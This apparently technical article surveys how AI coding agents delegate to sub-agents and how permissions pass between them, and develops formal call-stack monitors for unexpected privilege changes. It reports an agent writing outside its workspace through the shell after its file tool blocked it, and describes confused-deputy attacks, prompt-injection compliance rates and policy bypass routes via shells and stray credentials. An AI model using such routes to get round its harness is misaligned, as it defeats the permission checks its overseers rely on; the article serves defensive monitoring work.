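# Monitoring nested subtask delegation and privilege changes in AI agents

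## How AI agents delegate work and hold permissions

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until the task ends. Many agents can also delegate parts of a task to other agents, which may delegate further. Each agent has permissions, such as to read files, run programs or download data. These permissions can differ between agents and change during the task, so a monitor has to track both which agent delegated each subtask and what permissions each agent has at the time.

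So far, AI agents delegate work to other agents mostly in software development. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups and found that organisations rarely connect agents to one another deliberately. The main exception was coding tools, where commercial products already start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel.

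### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

The harness is the software around the model. It executes the model's actions, applies permission rules, starts further agents and feeds results back. The model only produces output, mostly text. To act, it emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies arguments, such as a file-reading tool and a path. The harness then runs or refuses the call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) defines tool calls broadly, as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit or act on information. Reads count because the returned text can influence the next action.

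Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of the loop as

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

where *f* is the model, *p* the user's request, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ the sequence of earlier actions and their results, and *M*ₜ whatever memory persists between sessions. The model samples the action *a*ₜ from all of this together. Executing the action changes the state of the outside world, *E*, and returns an observation:

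(*E*ₜ, *obs*ₜ) = *h*(*E*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ)

The agent adds each observation to its context before the next step, so the user's words, a web page and another agent's message can all end up together, although they carry very different authority. Siu and colleagues therefore keep permissions in a separate graph, where an edge from one source to another means that the first may access the second. User A has an edge to A's calendar but not to B's. The agent also has its own edges, which can cause problems because it may be able to access things that the person instructing it cannot.

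### Sub-agents and the delegation tree

A sub-agent is an agent instance that another agent, called its parent, starts to carry out part of the parent's task. When the sub-agent finishes, it returns a report to the parent, which continues with its own work. Reid and colleagues explain that one specification can run many times, and each running instance has its own context. Two instances of the same tester agent may serve different tasks under different permissions, so a log entry that records only "the tester" doesn't show which one acted.

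The delegation tree records which instance started which, beginning with the user's request. It does not record how information travelled. One sub-agent can write a file that a sub-agent in another branch later reads and acts on, and the tree will show no link between them. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep the two structures separate. They also warn that authority does not always pass down a single chain, because agents can delegate to peers and several lines of delegation can merge. Each instance still has only one parent, so the record of starts remains a tree, but authority that an agent later receives from a peer needs its own entry.

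The first agent acts under a user and an operator, the organisation that configures the agent and sets its policies. Surapani and colleagues place the user at the top and the operator directly below. A user may ask for something that the operator prohibits, and an operator may expose a tool that a particular user has no right to use. The first agent's permissions should therefore stay within both the user's and the operator's limits.

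### Grants and effective authority

A grant is the set of permissions explicitly given to one agent instance for one task, for example {read, test}. Effective authority is everything the instance can actually do through its grant, its credentials and its environment, and it is often broader than the grant.

Many services accept a static API key, a secret string that works for anyone who holds it. Surapani and colleagues point out that the service cannot tell the intended agent from any other holder. Operating systems also commonly let a program open any file that its user account may open, and the program only has to name the file. Security researchers call this ambient authority. An agent that can run shell commands on a developer's laptop may therefore be able to reach everything the developer's account can, including saved keys, unless the harness or the operating system blocks it.

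Permission grants are also coarse. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) distinguishes two checks that developers often conflate: capability gating, which determines which tools an agent has, and per-call authorization, which determines whether a particular call with particular arguments is allowed. An agent may be allowed to use a refund tool but not to refund a given amount to a given account. Checking the format of the arguments does not help, because an attacker's account number is as well formed as a customer's. The three agent frameworks that Mellafe Zuvic audited provided capability gating by default but left per-call authorization to the developer.

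### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its authority on behalf of a party who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

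According to Hardy, the problem arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's permissions, and had no way to specify which one it was using for which file. He adds that the code that wrote the debugging file was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the licence. To notice this, the staff would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

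Surapani and colleagues describe a version with agents. A user asks an orchestrator, the agent that splits up a task and assigns the parts, to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request planted by an outsider. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user had authorized only reading. The sub-agent holds a valid payment credential, so the payment goes through. The bank can verify the caller but can't see that an outsider's e-mail caused the call.

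Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent will read, and models differ widely in how often they comply. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which a planted request for an unauthorized call was presented as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind companies use for high-volume work, attempted the call in 60 percent of trials on average, against 19 percent for fifteen flagship models. Wording made a large difference. The rate for glm-4.7 rose from 28 percent under a crude request to 100 percent under the task-related one. These figures count attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts. Both groups contain high outliers, and the comparison of averages has no confidence interval, so it supports a general warning better than a precise ratio.

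Delegation adds a route that Hardy's compiler did not have. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that lacks a permission and asks another agent that has it to act on its behalf. The second agent tends to treat the request as an authorized instruction. In a variant, the first agent configures and starts a new agent for this purpose. This variant requires only that the system let agents start sub-agents.

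In the invoice case, no agent gained authority. The finance sub-agent could already make payments before the message arrived. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) makes the same distinction in its list of threats. In a confused deputy attack, an agent uses authority it already has in an unintended way. In privilege escalation, injected text leads an agent to acquire or exercise permissions beyond what its task requires. A monitor that checks only for changes in authority will catch some cases of privilege escalation but miss most confused deputy attacks.

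### A check outside the model

If text can steer the model, the model cannot be trusted to decide whether its own calls are allowed. The accepted design for a component that makes this decision is the reference monitor, which sits outside the program it supervises and checks every relevant action. The concept dates from the time of shared mainframes, when *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined US Air Force computers used by people with different security clearances. Anderson's panel was mainly concerned about a malicious user who could program the machine to bypass or suspend its controls. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, now requires a mechanism that is tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

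A language model meets none of these conditions. Surapani and colleagues grant that safety training lowers the rate at which models propose unauthorized actions, but the resulting compliance is probabilistic and leaves no record of a decision. A harness can meet the conditions, but does not do so automatically. If the agent can edit the harness's rules file, the harness is not tamperproof. If a script the agent wrote can reach the network without passing through the harness, the check is not always invoked.

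The policy also has to come from a source the model cannot influence. In Mellafe Zuvic's payment example, the check compares the account number the model proposes with the operator's list of verified accounts. Planted text can change the number but not the list. Monitors that only read records and raise an alarm afterwards depend on the same conditions, since an action that bypasses the recorded path leaves no record for them to check.

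### How authority changes during a task

A privilege change is any gain or loss in an agent instance's effective authority while a task runs. The table lists the main kinds and the evidence that would explain each.

| Change | What happens | What would account for it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant at start | A user or a parent agent starts an instance with stated permissions | The start record, if the giver was entitled to pass those permissions on |
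| User approval | The harness pauses at a call and the user allows it, once or for longer | The user's answer, with the call and the period it covers |
| Switch of permission mode | The harness moves to looser or stricter rules, for example from asking before each edit to accepting all edits | A command from the user or operator |
| Credential issued or found | A service issues a key to the instance, or the instance comes across one in a file or a tool's output | The issuer's record, tied to the task; finding a key creates no such record |
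| Edited configuration file | A person or an agent alters the file that sets the rules or the list of tools | An edit by someone entitled to set the rules |
| Assumed cloud role | The instance takes on a role at a cloud provider that carries other permissions | A grant that names the role for this task |
| Revocation | A user or operator withdraws a permission or cancels the task | The order, and proof that later uses of the permission fail |

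Agents sometimes gain permissions without taking any visible step. Surapani and colleagues describe tool-set drift, in which an agent approved to read a calendar later gains access to e-mail or payments because the list of available tools grew. This happens without anyone deploying new code or reconsidering the approval.

Removing an agent's permissions can also fail. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a worker agent that keeps a live tool token after the user cancels the task. Expiry dates only partly solve this, because a token can outlast its task. Reid and colleagues conclude that a revocation in the middle of a long delegation chain must interrupt the agents that are already running, and that a check at the start of the task is not enough.

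A privilege change is expected when a recorded, authorized grant accounts for it. The person or agent that made the grant must have been entitled to make it, and under the usual rule a parent agent can pass on only permissions it holds itself. The grant must also cover the specific permission, instance and time of the change. An unexpected privilege change is a gain that no such grant accounts for, or a revocation that somebody ordered but that did not take effect.

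The definition does not depend on intent. An agent may use a stray key because it was the shortest way to finish legitimate work, or a user may have approved a change that the harness failed to log. Both count as unexpected. An expected change can still be unwise. Surapani and colleagues observe that frequent approval requests tire people out and lead them to grant broad, lasting permissions. Those permissions are recorded, so they count as expected.

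### A running example

A user asks an orchestrator, O, to repair a failing build in a code repository. O uses a tester, T, and T uses a dependency checker, D, which examines the outside libraries the project relies on. The grants include four permissions: read (open files in the repository), write (change them), test (run the test suite) and fetch (download from the internet). No grant includes a fifth permission, deploy (publish the software to live servers). Seven events follow.

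1. The user starts O with {read, write, test, fetch}.
2. O starts T with {read, test}.
3. T starts D with {read, fetch}, although T does not hold fetch.
4. D uses a deploy credential that nobody granted.
5. D returns its report to T.
6. T returns to O and passes on D's report with its own.
7. O reads the reports and writes to the repository.

The delegation tree is a single line from the user through O and T to D. Events 3 and 4 are the suspect ones.

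For each event, a monitor has to determine who is acting for whom, which requires the delegation tree. It also has to determine what authority the agent is acting with, which requires the grants in force at that moment and whatever the agent's credentials and surroundings add to them. Finally, it has to determine how the agent obtained that authority, including who gave it, by which of the routes in the table, and whether the giver had the right to give it.

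## How current agent software passes permissions to sub-agents

In the running example, each agent receives its own grant. In current coding agents, however, a sub-agent's permissions usually come from the settings of its parent's session and from a definition file that lists the tools for that kind of sub-agent. Products combine these in different ways, and the sub-agent often ends up with as much effective authority as its parent.

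This section compares Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. All four edit files and run shell commands on a developer's machine. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of their internals. It is based on the source code of eleven coding agents as released in July 2026, nine of which can start sub-agents. Its account of Claude Code is less certain than the rest because it relies on a circulated snapshot of the source.

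These rules can change quickly. Soldani (2026) checked the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* against Anthropic's documentation on 12 November 2026, when Claude Code was at version 2.1.322. Anthropic had added 41 pages to that documentation and removed 29 since August.

### Starting a sub-agent in four products

In Claude Code, when the parent's model calls the tool that starts agents, the harness looks up the sub-agent's definition, which can allow or forbid particular tools and set a permission mode. Definitions can come from the product itself, a plugin, the user, the project, a command-line flag or the organisation's managed policy, with later sources in this list overriding earlier ones. A project's definition therefore overrides the user's, so a repository can change what a familiar sub-agent is allowed to do.

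The harness next gives the child its own working state. Barbaste and colleagues found that the child's records of tool decisions and refusals start empty. Claude Code returns to asking the user after a set number of refusals, and the parent's refusals do not count toward the child's total. Each of the child's tool calls then passes through up to three checks: fixed rules, a classifier model and a prompt to the user. Background sub-agents have only the first two, and the harness refuses any call that would have prompted the user.

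Claude Code also has a coordinator mode, in which a lead agent assigns work to others. The harness restricts these workers to an allowlist of 16 tools. The list omits the tool that starts agents, but it includes two shell tools and the tools for editing and writing files.

When a model in Codex CLI requests a new agent, the harness copies the parent's sandbox and execution policy to the child. The sandbox is an operating-system restriction on the files and network connections that a process can reach. The execution policy is a set of rules that allow a command, forbid it or require approval. The harness also sets how much conversation history the child receives and starts the child in its own thread. Developers can restrict a child further with a role file, such as the built-in explorer role.

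The history that Codex passes to a sub-agent can also give it authority. This history includes instructions, user messages and final answers, but not the tool calls in between. The sub-agent would therefore receive a key that the user typed into the conversation, but not one that appeared only in a tool's output.

Gemini CLI builds a separate set of tools for each sub-agent from that sub-agent's definition. The built-in generalist receives every registered tool, and other definitions can list fewer. The session's approval mode determines which calls need the user's consent. The modes range from Plan, which permits only reading, to Yolo, which approves everything.

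OpenCode's default permission rules allow everything inside the project folder but require approval before an agent touches outside directories or reads .env files, which often hold secrets. When an agent starts a child agent, the child inherits the parent's deny rules. According to a comparison table by Barbaste and colleagues, it also inherits the parent's rules on outside directories. The child's own definition sets all its other permissions, so if the parent has to ask before running a certain command, the child does not inherit that requirement.

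A sub-agent may therefore not inherit a limit that the developer left implicit. In the running example, T holds {read, test} and starts D with {read, fetch}. If T lacks fetch only because nobody granted it, OpenCode has no rule to pass on, and D's definition can allow fetch. If the developer wrote an explicit rule denying fetch to T, D inherits the denial.

A sub-agent's settings can also conflict with its parent's. Suppose a developer defines a reviewer as read-only, and a user starts it from a session in bypass mode, where the harness runs calls without asking. If the parent's mode takes precedence, the reviewer is not restricted to reading, even though its definition file still says read-only. Codex applies role files as a high-precedence layer of configuration, which suggests that the child's settings override the parent's. OpenCode applies the last matching rule, so the result depends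 on the order in which the harness joins the parent's and child's rule lists. A monitor that reads only definition files can therefore record the wrong permissions. It needs the final settings, after the harness has combined both sources.

Hermes, a coding agent from Nous Research, follows a stricter rule. It gives a child only tools that the parent also has, and it also withholds six tools, including the one for delegating further. A comment in its code reads "subagent must not gain tools the parent lacks". Under this rule, D would not receive fetch, because T does not have it. However, the child inherits the parent's credentials, so the tool limits don't restrict everything it could do with a key.

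### Testing inheritance directly

In October 2026, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026, *Ring-0 by Default*) tested what sub-agents can do in Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. They ran each product without its interactive interface in default, edits (which accepts file changes without asking) and bypass modes. They did not test OpenCode.

The test action was a write to a file outside the workspace, the folder that holds the project. Each run started in a fresh container with no internet access. A script replaced the model and issued the product's own tool calls, so the outcome depended only on the harness and not on whether a model chose to attempt the write. The researchers judged each run by the state of the container, because a tool can report success for an action that never happened. They counted the write as blocked only after confirming that the script had attempted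 it.

A child could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could. This held in all 45 runs, five for each of the nine combinations of product and mode. Starting a sub-agent was therefore not a way around the harness's limit on writing outside the workspace.

The products enforced that boundary differently. In default and edits modes, Codex relied on its sandbox and Claude Code on an approval prompt. Gemini's file tool checked the path itself, even in bypass mode. In all three products, a shell command in bypass mode reached the same path. When Li and colleagues repeated this part of the test with a real model, Gemini's agent wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, four times after its file tool had blocked the write.

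The inheritance result is convincing, but it covers only one action across one boundary. The scripted runs are deterministic, so the repeats mainly confirm that the set-up is reliable. Li and colleagues note that five successes out of five give a 95 percent interval with a lower bound of 0.57, and they claim only that no exception occurred. The nine combinations vary the product and the session's mode, so they test what a child receives by default, not how well a stricter definition would hold.

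### Counting what a sub-agent can bring about

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured a much wider range of actions. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file, and examined 13 configurations of Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. They used source code and experiments in simulated environments to work out which participants (the main assistant, the user, any model that reviews requests, and the sub-agents) could bring about each outcome.

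The method looks for the smallest sufficient groups. A group counts if its members can together bring about the outcome and would fail if any one of them left. The score of a participant *p* in a configuration *C* is

*a*(*p*) = (1/599) · Σₓ 1/*d*(*p*, *x*)

where *d*(*p*, *x*) is the size of the smallest such group that contains *p* and can bring about outcome *x*. A participant earns 1 for an outcome it can reach alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, and nothing if it cannot contribute. In the Codex mode that asks the user for approval, the main assistant can reach 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user. Its score is (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.764.

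| Configuration | Main assistant | General-purpose child | Specialised child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks for approval | 0.764 | 0.764 | – |
| Codex, full access | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |
| OpenCode, Build | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.896 (Explore) |
| Gemini, Default | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.115 (Investigator) |
| Gemini, Default with model review | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.067 (Investigator) |
| Gemini, Yolo | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.115 (Investigator) |

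General-purpose child agents match the main assistant in every row. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication, because the new agent can do what the first one could and no outcome requires more participants than before. By contrast, when a model reviewer is required, Gemini's main assistant drops from 0.527 to 0.338 because it now needs the reviewer's consent for almost everything. Having three agents in the running example therefore does not by itself mean that they check one another.

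Removing the file-writing tool from a sub-agent's tool list doesn't prevent it from writing files if it still has the shell. OpenCode's Explore agent is meant for searching code, but it scores as high as the main agent because it can use the shell to write, delete and download. The 16-tool list in Claude Code has the same weakness. Shorter tool lists do restrict Gemini's specialised sub-agents. Investigator, which has only reading tools, scores 0.115, and CLI Help scores zero.

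OpenCode's Plan configuration blocks the main agent from ordinary file editing. According to Barbaste and colleagues, a child should inherit that denial, but Chen and colleagues report that the Plan agent can delegate to children that edit files with the normal tools. Barbaste and colleagues studied July releases and Chen and colleagues accessed the source in August, so the code may have changed in between. The disagreement does not affect the scores, because the Plan agent and its children all keep the shell. Plan can reach the same 537 outcomes as the ordinary Build configuration.

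What a sub-agent can do also depends on the kind of control it inherits. Codex's command policy sends some file deletions for review. Chen and colleagues found that an assistant could open a shell that the policy allowed and run the same deletion there without another policy check. This worked inside the workspace, but outside it the sandbox still blocked the deletion until a reviewer approved it. OpenCode does not sandbox its shell, and a similar method there reached files outside the project without involving the user. The team reported these findings to both developers on 25 September 2026 and had received no confirmation by the time it published.

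The scores measure what a participant could do, and they weight all 599 outcomes equally, regardless of how likely or harmful each one is. The scores are also the same whether a user approves every request or reads each one carefully. A route the team missed could raise or lower an individual score. The finding that parents and general-purpose children score equally is more reliable than the exact scores, because the children have the same routes as the parent.

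### Frameworks that leave the rules to the developer

Many developers build their own agents with a framework, a library that supplies the loop, handles tools and connects several agents. *Delegation Without Trust* examined LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, along with the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The paper assessed each against eight requirements of its own, including that delegation can only narrow authority and that each action can be traced to permission granted by a human.

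The study ran only LangGraph, version 1.2.10. A scripted agent asked for tools outside its task, and LangGraph ran them. For CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5, the study examined the code that executes tools, and for MCP, it examined the specification of 28 July 2026. The three frameworks met none of the eight requirements by default. The paper acknowledges that none of the three is presented as an authorization system, so the result describes work left to the developer more than a failure to provide a promised feature.

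MCP did better. Its specification ties each access token to one server, so a calendar token won't work at a payment service, and has the server check the token outside the model. But it does not narrow authority when one agent delegates to another. Two of the paper's tables disagree on some of the remaining points. One gives MCP partial credit for key rotation and revocation and none for audit records, while the other does the opposite.

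The authors have an interest in finding this gap, because they work at VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents, and their paper proposes an authorization broker to fill it. An independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic supports their LangGraph result. The audit examined fixed versions of the public code for LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit.

By default, these frameworks have no per-call check just before a tool runs. LangChain's dispatcher looks up the requested tool by name and runs it with the model's arguments, unless the developer has added a step such as human approval. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. The Stripe toolkit restricts which actions are available and relies on the payment key's limits, then forwards the amount and customer the model chose.

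To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a fixed model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's in a simulated payment system. The audit did not test live services, and Stripe's own servers may apply checks that the public toolkit lacks.

Delegation has the same gap. If D receives a download tool through one of these frameworks, it can request any address unless the developer has added a check. D's grant should therefore list the addresses the task needs.

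### The case for inheritance and against it

Inheritance has practical advantages. A sub-agent carries out part of a job that the user has already approved, and asking again for each part would interrupt the user repeatedly. If the sub-agent is working in the background, the user may not be there to answer. Claude Code automatically refuses permission requests in that case, and OpenCode does the same when it runs without an interface. A sub-agent that starts with too few permissions will then fail at a legitimate step, and its parent has to redo the work or give up. Extra prompts may also add little protection, because people accept most of the permission requests they see, according to an Anthropic report cited by Chen and colleagues.

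Child agents also inherit their parent's restrictions. A Codex child starts inside its parent's sandbox without anyone having to configure it, and in 45 runs, Li and colleagues found no child that escaped its parent's limits. A product that built each child's permissions from scratch could easily give a child more access than its parent.

The main objection to inheritance is that the parent's permissions are meant for the whole task, and a sub-agent may do only part of it. D needs to read the list of libraries and download information about them, but if it inherits O's permissions through T, it can also change the repository. D reads text written by outsiders, so instructions planted in a library's documentation would reach an agent with far more authority than its job requires. If D could only summarise that text for O, the instructions would have to influence O as well to cause a change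 to the repository.

Li and colleagues found that under all three products, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. Developers often store keys in these variables. If the deploy credential in event 4 is stored this way and D has shell access, D can obtain it even if its tool list doesn't mention deployment.

Inheritance also gives a monitor less information. When every child receives the session's permissions, the harness does not set permissions separately for T or D, so event 3 may not be recorded as a privilege change. T's intended grant excluded fetch, but T could download files all along because O could, and D received the same ability. A monitor can recognise the discrepancy only if someone recorded T's intended grant.

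The case against full inheritance is stronger for sub-agents that read untrusted material. The Investigator in Gemini shows that a product can offer a sub-agent with much narrower permissions, and Hermes shows that a harness can apply a limit automatically. The downside of narrower grants is harder to judge, because Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues measured what agents could reach but did not count how many tasks would fail under such grants. In the running example, Hermes's rule would prevent D from downloading anything unless O first gave fetch to T or started D itself.

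The table gives the rules for each product, based on the July 2026 source code and the later tests.

| Product | Default inheritance | Can a child be narrowed? | Can it start further agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The limits of the parent's session; background children cannot ask the user | Yes, by tool lists and a permission mode in the definition, if the parent's mode does not override it | Yes; the 16-tool list for coordinator workers omits the tool for this |
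| Codex CLI | The parent's sandbox and execution policy | Yes, by role files and tool filtering | Yes; the harness tracks the depth |
| Gemini CLI | The limits of the parent's session; the generalist also gets all registered tools | Yes, by the tool list in the definition; most effective without a shell | Not locally; a definition can point to a remote agent |
| OpenCode | The parent's deny rules and its rules on outside directories | Yes, by the child's own rules, but a remaining shell undoes much of the effect | Off by default; developers can allow it for each agent |
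| Hermes, for contrast | Only tools the parent has, minus six; the parent's credentials | Yes, automatically | Off by default; an orchestrator role allows it |

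## Modelling nested delegation as a call stack

To follow delegation, a monitor needs a list of the agent instances that have started but not yet returned. Programs keep such a list for procedures in a call stack, where each call adds an entry and each return removes the latest one. Program verification researchers have built formal models on this pattern, and the models apply to agents with little change, provided that each parent waits for its sub-agent to return before it continues.

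### Delegation as a nested word

Three kinds of event are enough to describe a run. A call starts an agent instance. A return ends an instance and delivers its report to the parent. Every other step, such as a tool call or a switch of permission mode, is an internal event. With an opening bracket for each call and a closing bracket for each return, the seven events of the running example read:

⟨O  ⟨T  ⟨D  deploy  D⟩  T⟩  write

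A plain list of events gives only their order. A nested word also states which return belongs to which call. Alur, Arenas and colleagues (2008), in *First-Order and Temporal Logics for Nested Words*, define it as a sequence of symbols together with a set of call positions, a set of return positions and a matching relation μ that satisfies three conditions:

- If μ(*i*, *j*) holds, then *i* is a call, *j* is a return, and *i* comes before *j*.
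- No call has two returns, and no return has two calls.
- If a call *i* comes before a return *j*, then at least one of them has its partner between *i* and *j*, the end points included.

In the running example, the calls are {1, 2, 3}, the returns are {5, 6}, and μ = {(2, 6), (3, 5)}. Event 1 has no partner because O has not returned to the user by event 7. Alur and colleagues call such an event a pending call. If O returned in an eighth event, μ would also contain the pair (1, 8) and no call would be pending.

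The last condition rules out pairs that cross. Suppose T returned at event 5 while D was still working, and D returned at event 6. The intended pairs, (2, 5) and (3, 6), would break the condition for the call at 3 and the return at 5, because D returns after event 5 and T starts before event 3. A harness that lets a parent finish before its child therefore produces runs that no nested word describes correctly. Parallel sub-agents cause the same problem, which *SafePar* (2026) addresses for microservices by adding fork and join events.

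### An automaton with a stack

A finite automaton reads events one at a time and keeps only its current state, which comes from a fixed finite list. A visibly pushdown automaton has a stack as well. *Visibly Recursive Automata* (2026) gives a compact definition. The automaton has a finite set of states *Q*, some of them initial and some accepting, and a finite stack alphabet Γ, the set of values that a stack cell can hold. Each kind of event has its own transitions:

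- δ_call ⊆ *Q* × Σ_call × *Q* × Γ. A call symbol leads to a new state and pushes one value onto the stack.
- δ_ret ⊆ *Q* × Σ_ret × Γ × *Q*. A return symbol pops the top value, and the new state depends on that value.
- δ_int ⊆ *Q* × Σ_int × *Q*. An internal symbol changes only the state.

The word "visibly" means that the event alone determines whether the automaton pushes, pops or leaves the stack unchanged. An ordinary pushdown automaton may push or pop on any event. Two visibly pushdown automata that read the same events push and pop at the same moments, so a developer can merge two policies into one automaton. A developer can also always convert a nondeterministic visibly pushdown automaton, which may have several possible transitions at a given step, into a deterministic one, which has at most one. Neither is always possible with ordinary pushdown automata.

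In the running example, each stack value is a frame containing an instance's name and grant, and the automaton has two states, *ok* and *error*. When an instance *x* starts with grant *g*, the automaton pushes the frame (*x*, *g*). When *x* returns, the automaton pops the top frame and moves to *error* if that frame contains a different instance's name. Internal events change neither the stack nor the state.

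| Event | Kind | Stack afterwards, top frame on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User starts O | call | O {read, write, test, fetch} |
| 2. O starts T | call | O {read, write, test, fetch}, T {read, test} |
| 3. T starts D | call | O {read, write, test, fetch}, T {read, test}, D {read, fetch} |
| 4. D uses the deploy credential | internal | unchanged |
| 5. D returns | return | O {read, write, test, fetch}, T {read, test} |
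| 6. T returns | return | O {read, write, test, fetch} |
| 7. O writes | internal | unchanged |

The automaton stays in *ok* throughout because the example's calls and returns are in the correct order. The stack still holds the information a permission check would need. When T starts D at event 3, the top frame is T's and lacks the fetch permission. At event 4, the top frame is D's and lacks the deploy permission.

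Under the definition above, the automaton cannot read the stack on an internal event, so it cannot make that last comparison directly. Decker, Leucker and Thoma, in *Impartiality and Anticipation for Monitoring of Visibly Context-free Properties*, use a variant that can read the top cell on every transition. This variant is only a convenience, because the stricter automaton can keep a copy of the top frame in its state and save the previous copy on the stack at each call.

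Their variant also covers a return that arrives when no instance is open. A special symbol marks the bottom of the stack, and a return does not remove it. A monitor can treat this case as an error too, because either the log is missing a start event or something outside the harness produced the return.

The definition requires Γ to be finite, but a harness that runs for months keeps creating new instance names. A monitor would therefore store the name in the frame as data and test only whether it equals the name on the return event.

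### Unbounded and capped depth

A finite automaton without a stack cannot match calls to returns at every depth. Suppose that a monitor has *n* states and that an agent starts a copy of itself, which starts another copy, and so on. The runs with 0, 1, 2, …, *n* starts number *n* + 1, but the monitor has only *n* states, so two of these runs, with *i* starts and a larger number *j*, leave it in the same state. If *i* instances then return in each run, every instance has returned in the shorter run, while *j* − *i* are still open in the longer one. The monitor is again in the same state in both runs, so it gives the same result for whether any instance is still open, and that result is wrong for one of them.

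A counter would solve that version of the problem, but it is not enough when the monitor has to check something about each return, such as whether the permission mode is back to what it was before the call. The monitor then has to save the mode at each call and read the saved modes back in reverse order.

A cap on depth makes the number of possible stacks finite. With four permission modes and a maximum depth of five, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 full stacks, or 1,365 stacks if the shorter and empty ones count too. An automaton without a stack needs a separate state for each of them, while a monitor with a stack needs only five cells. If the automaton used the same state for two different stacks, a series of returns would eventually reach a level at which they differ, and the automaton would check for the wrong mode in one of the two cases.

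| Depth cap | Contents of a frame | Possible full stacks | Cells to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | one of 4 modes | 4⁵ = 1,024 | 5 |
| 10 | one of 4 modes | 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 | 10 |
| 5 | any subset of 5 permissions | 32⁵ = 33,554,432 | 5 |

A stack gives a shorter description than a finite automaton, and nobody has to rebuild the monitor when a developer raises the depth cap. The two need the same amount of memory, since five cells with four possible values each take ten bits, and so does a number identifying one of 1,024 automaton states. But the automaton's list of states and transitions, which someone has to generate and check, grows with the cap. If a harness caps its depth at two or three and the frames are simple, a finite automaton is enough.

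### CaRet, a logic of calls and returns

Developers usually write properties in a temporal logic rather than writing automata by hand, and a program compiles each property into a monitor. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, adds a few operators to ordinary logic. G*p* means that *p* holds now and at every later event, F*p* means that *p* holds now or at some later event, and X*p* means that *p* holds at the next event. Alur and colleagues note that LTL over plain sequences cannot express many useful properties of procedures, including conditions that link the start of a procedure to its end.

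Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan introduced CaRet in 2004 to fill this gap. It keeps the operators of LTL and adds versions that follow the nesting. The abstract next step, written Xᵃ, goes from a call directly to its matching return. From any other event it goes to the following event, unless that event is a return, which ends the current procedure and leaves no abstract next step.

In the running example, the ordinary next event after O starts T is event 3, where T starts D. The abstract next event is event 6, where T returns, followed by event 7, where O writes. O's abstract path contains what O itself did and received. T's path is events 3 and 5, and D's is event 4 alone. An instance's abstract path thus resembles the transcript in its own context, where a sub-agent's work appears only as a request and a report.

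These paths are finite even when the whole run goes on indefinitely. Pucella's *The Finite and the Infinite in Temporal Logic* examines how this affects the next operator, which has nothing to refer to at the last event of a path. The logic therefore needs a strong form of the operator, which requires that a next event exist and satisfy the condition, and a weak form, which imposes the condition only if a next event exists.

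CaRet also has an operator that steps from an event to its caller, the call that started the current instance. From event 4 it leads to event 3, where T started D, and applying it again leads to event 2. Decker and colleagues describe repeated use of this operator as walking up the call stack, and stack inspection uses the same walk to judge a privileged action. Alur and colleagues define the innermost call only for calls with a matching return. A live monitor has to act before those returns happen, so it treats the top open frame as the caller.

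**Restoring a permission mode.** Suppose that the log gives the mode in force just before each call and just after each return. For each mode *m*, the property is

G(call ∧ *m* → Xᵃ *m*)

with Xᵃ in its weak form. Whenever an agent starts a sub-agent in mode *m*, the mode at the matching return must be *m* as well.

Suppose the session is in *ask* mode when T starts D at event 3, and D switches it to *bypass* while using the deploy credential. If *bypass* is still on when D returns at event 5, the property fails because the call and its return have different modes. An LTL formula that required some later return in *ask* mode could miss this violation. If the mode went back to *ask* before T returned at event 6, T's return would satisfy the formula, even though T had worked in *bypass* mode after D returned.

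The property also fails when the user deliberately changes the mode during D's work. To allow for this, the automaton can store the user's latest choice and check for that mode, instead of the saved one, for every frame that was already open when the user made the change. The log then has to record whether the user or an agent switched the mode.

**Returning in order.** For each instance *x*, the property that a sub-agent returns before its parent is

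G(call ∧ *x* → Xᵃ *x*)

The return that matches the start of *x* must carry the name *x*. This constrains the order of returns, because the brackets pair each return with the latest call still open, whatever name the return carries. If T returned while D was still working, T's return would pair with D's start, and the names would not match. With the weak Xᵃ, the property allows a sub-agent that has not yet returned, while the strong form also requires it to return eventually.

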